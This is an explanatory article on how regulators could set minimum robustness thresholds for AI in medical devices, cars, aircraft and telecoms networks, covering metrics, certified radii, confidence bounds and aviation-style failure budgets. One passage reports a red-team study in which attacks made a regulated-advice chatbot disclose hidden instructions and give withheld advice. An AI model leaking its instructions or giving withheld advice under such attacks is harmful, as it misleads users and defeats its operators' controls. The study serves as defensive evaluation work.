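# Minimum robustness thresholds for AI in telecommunications, medicine, vehicles and aircraft

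## What a minimum robustness threshold consists of

A minimum robustness threshold is a binding limit on how much worse an artificial intelligence (AI) system may perform when its inputs or surroundings change. Regulators of medical devices, cars, aircraft and telecommunications networks could require an AI system to meet such a limit before it is allowed to diagnose patients, drive, assist a pilot or run a network. Most of these systems learn from examples, and how well they perform on similar inputs is a poor guide to how well they perform on different ones, such as scans from a different machine, camera images of a wet road, readings from a failing sensor, or data altered to deceive them. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain a stated aspect of its performance under stated changes like these. Each change that the system should withstand, whether accidental or deliberate, is called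 a perturbation.

The same classifier can fail a threshold that limits the loss of accuracy and pass one that sets a minimum accuracy. For example, a classifier that marks medical scans as diseased or healthy might be right on 920 of 1,000 ordinary scans and 870 of 1,000 scans from another manufacturer's scanner. It would fail a rule that allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points between the two scanners, because its accuracy drops by 5 points, from 92% to 87%, but it would pass a rule that requires at least 85% on every scanner.

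The two rules differ in the kind of tolerance they set, meaning the largest loss of performance, or the highest failure rate, that a rule allows. A relative tolerance is measured from the system's baseline, which is its own performance in ordinary conditions. An absolute tolerance is a fixed level, whatever the baseline. A relative tolerance on its own gives developers a reason to report a modest baseline. A classifier that scores 86% on the ordinary scanner and 85% on the new one passes both rules, although it misreads 150 of the new scans, 20 more than the classifier that lost 5 points. One that drops from 99% to 95% misreads only 50 but fails the 3-point rule. An absolute tolerance on its own would let a system drop from 99% to 85%, even though such a large drop suggests that the system depends on some quirk of the first scanner and may do worse still on a third.

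The size of the loss also depends on how it is calculated. The scan classifier's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, or 5.4% of its baseline (1 − 0.87/0.92), while its errors rose from 80 to 130, an increase of 62.5%. The classifier would pass a tolerance of "5%" if that meant percentage points, but fail if it meant a share of the baseline.

Real systems show the same split. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. On clean photographs, AlexNet, a network from 2012, was wrong 43.5% of the time and the newer ResNet-50 23.9% of the time. On the corrupted ones, ResNet-50 made on average about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich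 then subtracted each network's errors on clean photographs to compare only the extra errors that corruption caused. The improvement almost disappeared, which means the newer networks were more accurate but hardly more robust.

A rule can combine both kinds of tolerance. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose this formula for the pass mark of a generative AI system under European law:

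$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum for the whole field, $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the performance that the provider claims in its own documents, and $\delta$ is the largest drop allowed. With a floor of 85%, a baseline of 92% and a $\delta$ of 3 points, the pass mark for the scan classifier is 89%, which it does not reach. The classifier with the 86% baseline needs only 85% and passes. A provider that claims lower performance can therefore still get a lower pass mark, though never one below the floor. Paul and Nandy address this by having the provider record where each of the three numbers came from, so that an assessor can dispute them.

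### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

The word "robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what must be robust and what it must be robust to. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and arrives at them by criticizing existing definitions. The neural network standard that European standards bodies have adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which is impossible to achieve or test. Researchers use more specific definitions but disagree with one another. In computer vision alone, the word can mean accuracy on new images, accuracy on corrupted images or resistance to attack.

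"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to hold steady. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scans show disease. A program that always answers "healthy" is right on 900 of them, whichever scanner is used. It passes the 85% rule, and it passes the 3-point rule because its accuracy doesn't drop, but it never detects disease. A regulator who worries about missed disease therefore has to set the tolerance on sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the system catches. The right measure depends on the harm. Tamponi and colleagues contrast two systems to show this. A filter that selects videos for children may block many harmless ones as long as it lets almost nothing harmful through, while the operator of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms in order to catch nearly every thief.

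The "robustness to what" part of a threshold specifies which perturbations the system must withstand. The literature divides them into natural ones, such as noise, weather or a new group of patients, and adversarial ones, which are designed to cause mistakes. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies that used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images. Both reported AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. In one study, the developers tested a system for detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, at three strengths each. In the other, the developers trained a system to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Good results on one test would not show how well a system would do on the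 other. If the tuberculosis system had been tested only against attacks, a hospital in Ohio would still know little about how well it works on American patients.

The answer to the second question also defines the system's operating domain, the conditions in which it is approved to work, such as particular scanners, patients, roads or weather.

### The parts of a complete threshold

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to find out what an audit of robustness has to cover. A test, on their account, has to specify the system, the behaviour that should hold, the disturbances, the procedure and the criteria for acceptance. That is enough for a test. A threshold that binds a company needs two more things, a required level of confidence in the result and a consequence for failing.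 For the scan classifier, a complete version might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the scan classifier |
|---|---|
| Robustness metric | Share of diseased scans that the system marks as diseased |
| Perturbations or operating domain | Scans of adults from any of six named scanner models |
| Limit | At least 85%, and at most 3 points below the result on the original scanner |
| Test procedure | An independent laboratory runs 1,000 diseased scans per scanner model, none of which the developer has seen |
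| Confidence | The 95% confidence bound, and not only the score, must clear the 85% |
| Consequence | No approval for use with a scanner model on which the system fails |

If a threshold doesn't specify the metric, the same network can pass or fail it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified 94.85% of clean photographs correctly. When random noise shifted every pixel by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, 97.64% of its correct answers stayed correct. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of programs that search for the most damaging small change, its accuracy was zero. This network would pass a rule of "at least 90% under small perturbations" if the regulator meant random noise, but fail it if the regulator meant AutoAttack.

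The size and distribution of the perturbation matter nearly as much, so "robust to noise" is too vague to serve as a threshold. With noise of up to 0.12 instead of 0.03, the same network kept 47.07% of its correct answers. When the noise followed a bell curve of the same nominal size, it kept 30.6%.

If a rule doesn't set a limit, someone still has to choose one. Paul and Nandy point out that an engineer who turns a phrase like "appropriate levels" into an automatic check must enter a number, and that nobody outside the company can see a number in a script.

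Gaps in the test procedure are harder to spot. One is the failure to specify which cases count. Zhang and colleagues follow the convention of scoring resistance to random noise only on images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added, since keeping a wrong answer does not show robustness. By this measure, a network with adversarial training, which learns from images already altered by an attack, scores 99.63% and an ordinary network scores 97.64%. But the adversarially trained network classifies only 83.83% of clean photographs correctly. Multiplying each network's accuracy on clean photographs by its noise score, and ignoring the few wrong answers that noise happens to correct, shows that the ordinary network is right on about 93% of all noisy photographs and the adversarially trained one on about 84%. Both measures are defensible, but they rank the networks differently,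 so a rule that does not specify one lets the applicant choose. Another gap is allowing developers to train on the corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this because earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not thereby learn to cope with other types. A developer who knows the exact test can therefore pass it while gaining little robustness to anything else.

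Without a confidence requirement, a system can pass partly by luck. The confidence bound is the worst true value still consistent with the results at a stated confidence. For the classifier's score of 870 out of 1,000, or 87%, the 95% confidence bound is about 85.1% if the full 5% chance of error is placed on the lower side, which meets the 85% limit. If the 5% is split between both sides, the bound is about 84.8%, which misses it. With 87 right out of 100, the lower bound would be about 80%.

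A threshold with no consequence for missing it is only a benchmark. *PRBench* has a public leaderboard of 229 trained models, but nobody loses a licence for ranking low on it. Consequences vary in severity. The mildest useful one is a narrower operating domain, as in the table above. A regulator may instead refuse approval altogether, order a recall or impose a fine.

### The main families of robustness metric

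In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the system's answer to an input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $A$ is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

Loss of accuracy under natural corruption is the simplest metric and the one that the scan example used. As a share of the baseline, in the form that *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images, gives it, the loss is

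$$D = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

For the scan classifier, $D$ is 5.4%. The same idea also applies to systems that control something and have no single correct answer. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) defines such a metric for software that advises the operators of congested power grids. The metric is the total reward the software earns in undisturbed operation minus the total it earns while a second program disturbs it. A metric for software that routes traffic through a telephone network could take the same form, with dropped calls or delay in place of the reward. The weakness of all these metrics is that they cover only the corruptions in the test.

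Accuracy under worst-case perturbation counts an input as a success only if no change up to a size $\varepsilon$ produces a wrong answer:

$$A_{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. If a test uses 1,000 road signs and an attacker can find a harmful change of size $\varepsilon$ for 400 of them, $A_{\varepsilon}$ is 60%. Testers usually run attacks and count the inputs that survive, which gives only an upper bound on $A_{\varepsilon}$ because an attack can miss harmful changes. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore distinguishes "no harmful change exists" from "this attack did not find one". *VanillaBench* (2026) compares image networks built to resist attack. On ImageNet, they keep between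 26% and 64% accuracy when each pixel's brightness can change by at most 4 steps out of 255. A regulator who required 85% at that $\varepsilon$ would have approved none of them. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) suggests plotting accuracy against a range of perturbation sizes, but whoever sets a threshold still has to choose a point on that curve.

A certified radius replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, add random noise to an input many times over, and let the most frequent answer win. If the winning answer comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then no change smaller than

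$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a winner at 90% and a runner-up at 10%, the radius is about 0.64. The intuition is that a small deliberate change can shift the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and if the winner leads by enough, a slight shift cannot overturn it. To turn the radius into a metric for a whole system, testers report certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which the answer is right and the radius is at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

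*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard method of proof needs between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the network for each input, and that its own shortcut reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten. The proof covers only one way of measuring a change to the input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the technique to software that looks for attacks in network traffic, and certifies radii of 0.05 and 0.15 for the overall size of a change, combined across all the features of the traffic. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.05 can produce a change with an overall size of about 0.19 to 0.26, which exceeds both radii, so an operator with a valid certificate could still be vulnerable to that attacker.

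The probability of failure under random perturbation drops the attacker and asks how often chance alone would cause a mistake:

$$P_{\text{fail}}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) \ne y\right]$$

For the ordinary network in *PRBench*, the average probability of failure was 2.36% with noise of up to 0.03. A rule could cap that average, or it could cap the probability for each input and count how many inputs comply. The second version is stricter because an average can hide a minority of fragile cases. Of the images this network had classified correctly, only 89.82% stayed correct at least 99 times in 100. Zhang and colleagues think that the probability of failure suits most applications better than the worst case, since it allows for a small residual risk. However, calculating it requires knowing how perturbations are distributed in the world. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025)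 addresses cases where that distribution is unknown, as it usually is before a system goes into service.

The worst result across subgroups or sites is the accuracy of the weakest group $g$:

$$A_{\min} = \min_{g} A_g$$

Suppose the 1,000 scans from the second scanner came from three hospitals, and the classifier was right on 368 of 400 at the first, 360 of 400 at the second and 142 of 200 at the third. With 870 correct overall, it passes a threshold of 85%, but its accuracy at the third hospital is only 71%. The result depends on how finely the tester divides the cases. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) treats types of image corruption as groups, reports results for both 4 broad families and all 15 types, and warns against drawing conclusions about corruptions outside the set. Finer groups expose more weak spots but contain fewer cases each, so some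 will look bad by chance.

Failures per hour or per mile divide the number of failures $k$ by the exposure $T$:

$$\lambda = \frac{k}{T}$$

Three failures in 1.5 million miles is a rate of two per million miles. The perturbations come from the driving or flying itself rather than from a tester, so the rate is meaningful only with a description of the exposure. A million miles on dry motorways is a different test from a million miles on city streets in winter. A rule also has to define what counts as a failure, which could be a collision, a near miss, or any occasion on which a human had to take over.

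Detection of inputs outside the operating domain measures whether a system recognises that it should not answer. It takes two rates:

$$\text{detection} = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{outside}], \qquad \text{false alarm} = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{inside}]$$

If a classifier approved for adults receives 200 scans of children and refuses 180, its detection rate is 90%. If it also refuses 30 of 1,000 adult scans, its false alarm rate is 3%. A minimum detection rate is worthless on its own, because a system that refuses everything meets it. Metrics can also conflict in how they treat refusals. In the study of network traffic, certified accuracy counts every refusal to answer as a failure, but a regulator using a detection metric may want the system to refuse in the same case.

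### Accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity

Accuracy is how often a system is right under the test conditions. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when conditions change, and improving one can reduce the other. In *VanillaBench*, ImageNet networks built to resist attack were 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of matching design. A strict limit on worst-case performance could therefore cause more everyday errors for patients or drivers than it prevents, so a regulator who sets one also needs to set a minimum for ordinary accuracy.

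Engineers use "reliability" to mean working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A server that crashes once a year in a cool, well-run room is reliable. Robustness concerns whether it keeps running when the cooling fails. Failures per hour measure reliability when operating conditions are routine, and begin to measure robustness when they include the bad weather, faulty sensors and odd traffic that the system should withstand.

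Cybersecurity protects a system and its data against people who mean harm. It overlaps with robustness when the attacker works through the inputs, as with a doctored image, but it also covers threats such as stolen passwords and altered software. Some cases are hard to classify. Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks on a chatbot that gave regulated advice. In 23% of the attacks the chatbot disclosed its hidden instructions, and in 8% it gave advice that it should have withheld. Paul and Nandy count both under robustness, though a leak of hidden instructions is a breach of confidentiality and need not make any answer less accurate.

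### Who can impose a threshold

Legislatures pass laws. Regulatory agencies empowered by law make rules, which bind companies just as firmly. Guidance describes the evidence an agency expects to see, but a company may satisfy the rule in another way if it can persuade the agency. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish voluntary standards, which are compulsory only if a law, rule or contract makes them so.

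In practice, the line between voluntary and binding standards is blurred. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, describes how international standards such as ISO 26262, on the safety of electronics in road vehicles, often form the basis of national requirements. In the European Union, a provider that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, so a numerical threshold in such a standard would come close to having the force of law. The Act itself sets no number for robustness and requires only an "appropriate" level, but Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Standards for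 trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), general standards can require a company to evaluate robustness but can't set the limits by themselves, because the tolerable amount of error depends on the sector and the limits have to come from there.

Sector regulators differ in whom they can bind and when. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certify a design before an airline may fly it, and can refuse a manufacturer whose system misses a limit. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the sale of medical devices, including diagnostic software. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, independent "notified bodies" certify all but the lowest-risk products. These medical device powers apply to manufacturers but largely not to the doctors who read the results.

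For cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them, and the agency can order a recall afterwards. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. A National Academies committee reports that the FAA generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often comes in near the end. The committee wants regulation in general to rely more on proof of safety before wide use and less on investigation after accidents. Minimum thresholds are one way to do that, and they would be a larger change for NHTSA than for the FAA.

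Telecommunications regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States and Ofcom in the United Kingdom, regulate network operators through licences and duties to keep services secure and running. They also control which radio equipment may be sold. The software that directs traffic inside a network does not usually need their approval, so a robustness threshold for it would most naturally be a duty on the operator.

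### Where the number could come from

The 85% in the scan example was arbitrary, and the sectors disagree about how to set such a number. In aviation, the dominant view is that regulators should start with the rate of serious accidents the public will tolerate and work back to the failure rate allowed for each part of the aircraft. Medical regulators instead require the AI to match the performance of a clinician or an existing device. Vehicle regulators have favoured fixed pass-or-fail tests, such as braking for a dummy pedestrian at a set speed.

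Others reject a general numerical threshold. Some would have an independent auditor judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Others would wait to set limits until in-service monitoring, the collection of performance data and incident reports from deployed systems, has shown which limits matter. Under the EU AI Act and in much of telecommunications, the provider declares its own level and must then meet it.

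## Limits derived from a tolerable failure rate, as in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators start from the rate of serious accidents that the public will accept, and engineers divide that allowance among the aircraft's systems, giving each supplier a number to design to. The main argument for treating AI the same way is that the allowance doesn't depend on the technology. A crash is no more acceptable when a neural network causes it than when a valve does, so a network that replaces a valve should meet the valve's share of the allowance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) starts from the same premise, writing in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Setting limits this way puts the strictest demands on the few functions that can kill people. It also makes the acceptable amount of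 harm a public decision, which developers would otherwise make by choosing when to stop testing.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known limit of this kind is a probability of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document on the safety of airliner systems, traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them resulted from the aircraft's systems. Accidents of that sort should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours. Checking that all possible system failures together stayed below that rate was impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave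 each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it. If 1,000 planes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine such accidents. The FAA denies that its figures are targets for accidents. It defends them on the grounds that aircraft designed to them and to the related rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

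The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different account, in which system failures were causing about four accidents per ten million hours and the objective became one per ten million because regulators wanted an improvement. The same $10^{-9}$ figure can therefore correspond to the existing accident rate or to a quarter of it, depending on the account.

The binding American rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but does not give a figure. The FAA's guidance interprets that phrase as $10^{-9}$, though the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times higher. Less severe failures have looser limits. The letters in the table are development assurance levels, which determine how rigorously the developer has to work.

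| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ or less | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
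| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About $10^{-3}$ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A single camera feeding a single neural network therefore could not perform a function on which the aircraft's survival depends, however well the network scores in tests, because a lens or a processor can break.

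### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often pumps wear out from the records of many pumps. Software doesn't wear out, but any fault in it is present from the first flight and appears whenever the triggering inputs arrive. Its failure rate is therefore the rate at which aircraft meet those inputs, which nobody knows in advance. The FAA uses probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex functions, which nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process as evidence that errors are few.

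DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, sets more objectives for software whose malfunction would have worse consequences: 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level C, the developer's tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. At all three levels, the developer must trace the code back to requirements.

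A neural network can pass these checks whether or not it is safe. Processing a single photograph may execute every statement in its code, because the network applies the same multiplications to every image, and no line of code corresponds to "recognise a fuel truck". The only other evidence is statistical and comes from the network's behaviour on data. Aviation has never had to rely on such evidence for software.

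*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a finding that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, but its source for this dates from 2011. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had mistakenly rated the hazard as less than catastrophic and assumed that pilots would respond in time. Every number and level in the table depends on the hazard rating, so rating a hazard too low loosens all the requirements that follow from it. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements a 2020 instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

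### Dividing the budget around a neural network

Suppose that a camera on an airliner looks for obstacles on the runway, and a neural network classifies ten frames a second as clear or blocked. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong one were catastrophic, the error allowed per frame would be

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{36{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}$$

The ordinary image network in *PRBench* changed 2.36% of its correct answers under mild random noise, a rate nearly a trillion times higher.

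A sensible designer would not rely on a single frame, though. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, and the system overlooks the obstacle only if the network misses it in ten consecutive frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene through the same lens, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. If one miss in 100 has a lasting cause, such as low sun or a vehicle that was absent from the training data, the chance of missing all ten frames is about $0.01 \times 0.01$, or $10^{-4}$. An eleventh frame hardly helps, because checking more frames filters out momentary errors but not lasting ones.

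The useful quantity is therefore the chance of a lasting miss per obstacle, and other parts of the system have to supply the rest of the safety. For example, suppose an obstacle that would destroy the aircraft appears once in 10,000 flight hours, the network misses one such obstacle in 1,000, and a radar misses one in 100 of those:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-9}$$

The network now has to detect 99.9% of obstacles in all the light and weather of its operating domain. This is an ordinary robustness threshold, derived from the failure rate tolerated for the aircraft. The FAA's guidance contains a similar calculation for hidden failures. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a backup has failed unnoticed, the component it backs up is allowed to fail about once in a million hours.

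Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. If small dark objects are hard for both devices to detect, so that the radar misses one in five of the obstacles that the network misses, the total rises to $2 \times 10^{-8}$, 20 times the limit. A second camera would help less than radar because low sun dazzles both cameras, and two networks trained on the same photographs may fail on the same unfamiliar vehicle. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and expects specific studies of it that cover shared design errors as well as shared causes such as fire or lightning.

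A monitor can help meet the tolerable failure rate by recognising inputs outside the operating domain and handing over to a simpler system. If it catches 90% of the network's lasting misses in time, the network can be allowed ten times as many. The monitor then needs its own limits, and the FAA wants manufacturers to assess false warnings as well as missing ones.

The analysis assigns no failure rate to pilots, because the FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. Instead, if the crew can recognise the warning and the response doesn't overload them, the analysis may treat the response as successful. That is reasonable for a fire bell, but an AI assistant's wrong answer may look just like a right one. EASA notes that people may trust such systems too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

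### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Regulators have so far left the network's share of the tolerable failure rate to the safety assessment of each aircraft. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists its main subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, with a second proposal to follow in 2026. In its September 2026 account of the framework, EASA asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", including robustness tests, representative data, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask whether a model performs at "an appropriate level" but gives no figure.

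EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal that month, while Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. EASA is expanding its guidance before finalising these rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its concept paper on AI to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. In these cases, the pilot can no longer mitigate any of the risk. EASA has also not settled how a manufacturer would prove compliance. It set up the research project behind its *MLEAP Final Report* because its guidance had left several areas without "efficient and practicable means of compliance".

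The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also contains no robustness limit. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and it favours starting with low-risk uses. An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

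The most concrete document is the seventh draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint standard from the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft sets objectives for the development process and scales them to the severity of a failure. It stops at assurance level C, so a developer cannot use it for a network that needs level A or B. Under the industry's guidelines for aircraft systems, however, a level C network may still contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided that an independent component meets level A. In the runway example, the radar would be the level A component.

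The committee's presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also classes a finished model as software, which is either correct or incorrect. These statements are consistent only if the requirement includes a permitted error rate, so that a network that misses one obstacle in 1,000 can count as correct. The standard leaves that rate to the requirements for the whole system. Reviewers sent about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

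### The risk ratio in collision avoidance

Aviation does have a numerical limit on the quality of a computer's decisions. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilot to climb or descend when one comes too close. Engineers judge its advice by a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr[\text{collision with the system}]}{\Pr[\text{collision without the system}]}$$

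Standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, cap the ratio at 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system, 0.04 when both aircraft have one and both pilots respond, and 0.32 when the other aircraft has one but its pilot doesn't respond. Engineers check this by simulating a large set of encounters twice, with and without the system's advice. If 1,000 encounters with unequipped aircraft end in collision without the system, at most 180 may do so with it.

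This comes close to a complete robustness threshold because it has a metric, a limit and specified conditions, including errors in the altitude readings and a standard delay before the pilot reacts. It works for any decision method because it measures only outcomes. ACAS X, the newer generation of these systems, takes its advice from a table computed in advance by an optimisation program. Researchers have compressed the table for the drone version into neural networks of about 300 neurons, and the same simulations can evaluate these networks too. The software that generates the advice must still meet its assurance level, so the ratio is an addition to the assurance process.

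The 180 remaining collisions include both those that the system failed to prevent and those that its advice caused, and the ratio counts them the same way. A system that failed to prevent 20 and caused 160 would pass as easily as one that failed to prevent 160 and caused 20, so analysts usually report the two separately. The ratio also depends on the simulated encounters, which may go out of date as drones and new routes change the traffic.

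### A fatality rate for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 applies this approach to the approval of driverless vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to define its own criteria for acceptable residual risk. A footnote adds that, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing driverless vehicles to market. This figure is a suggestion, and the manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

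The limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour comes from road statistics. It resembles the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems, but that allowance is a rate of accidents rather than deaths. Under the EU's scheme for small series, a manufacturer may register up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If 1,500 of them drove ten hours a day, they would cover about 5.5 million hours a year, and a failure rate at the limit would result in roughly one death every two years.

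The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calls the figure an example and criticises it for being based on road accidents in general. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also consider how competent and careful drivers perform, where data exist. An average that includes drunk and reckless drivers is easier to match than the performance of competent and careful drivers. The JRC mentions injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as alternatives, and suggests that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

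*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 without changing the footnote. It lets the approval authority choose the pass and fail criteria for tests of automated valet parking, which the Commission wants to open to large-scale production.

### Separating the limit from its measurement

Levy and Perl propose a general procedure for approving AI, based on the aviation approach. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and an input domain, $\varepsilon$, which describes the variations that the system must withstand. Then the developer samples the system's behaviour within $\varepsilon$ and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate, using the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA. The system passes if the bound is no higher than $\delta$. A material update or a change of domain requires a new test.

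The split is meant to separate a value judgement from a measurement. Levy and Perl compare $\delta$ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die at legal speeds. Engineers can't derive such a number, so an authority has to choose it. In Paul and Nandy's formula, a provider can lower its pass mark by claiming a lower baseline. Levy and Perl's proposal prevents this because the provider has no part in setting the limit.

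Their worked case is a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. They take $\delta = 10^{-9}$ per hour from aviation and divide it among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each disturbance $i$ has a weight $\omega_i$ for how often it occurs:

$$\sum_i \omega_i \Pr[\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i] \le \delta$$

Levy and Perl give no values for the weights. If noise is always present, glare takes up 5% of driving time and scratched lenses 1%, then limits of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for noise, $10^{-8}$ for glare and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for scratches, weighted by those shares, add up to $10^{-9}$. A developer whose system misses only the glare limit knows to improve how it handles glare.

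But the sum leaves out combinations, and low sun and a scratched lens together may be much worse than either alone. The JRC warns that adding residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, since the dangerous cases tend to be rare. It accepts splitting a target among several shortcomings only if they are to some degree statistically independent and cause harm only when they coincide.

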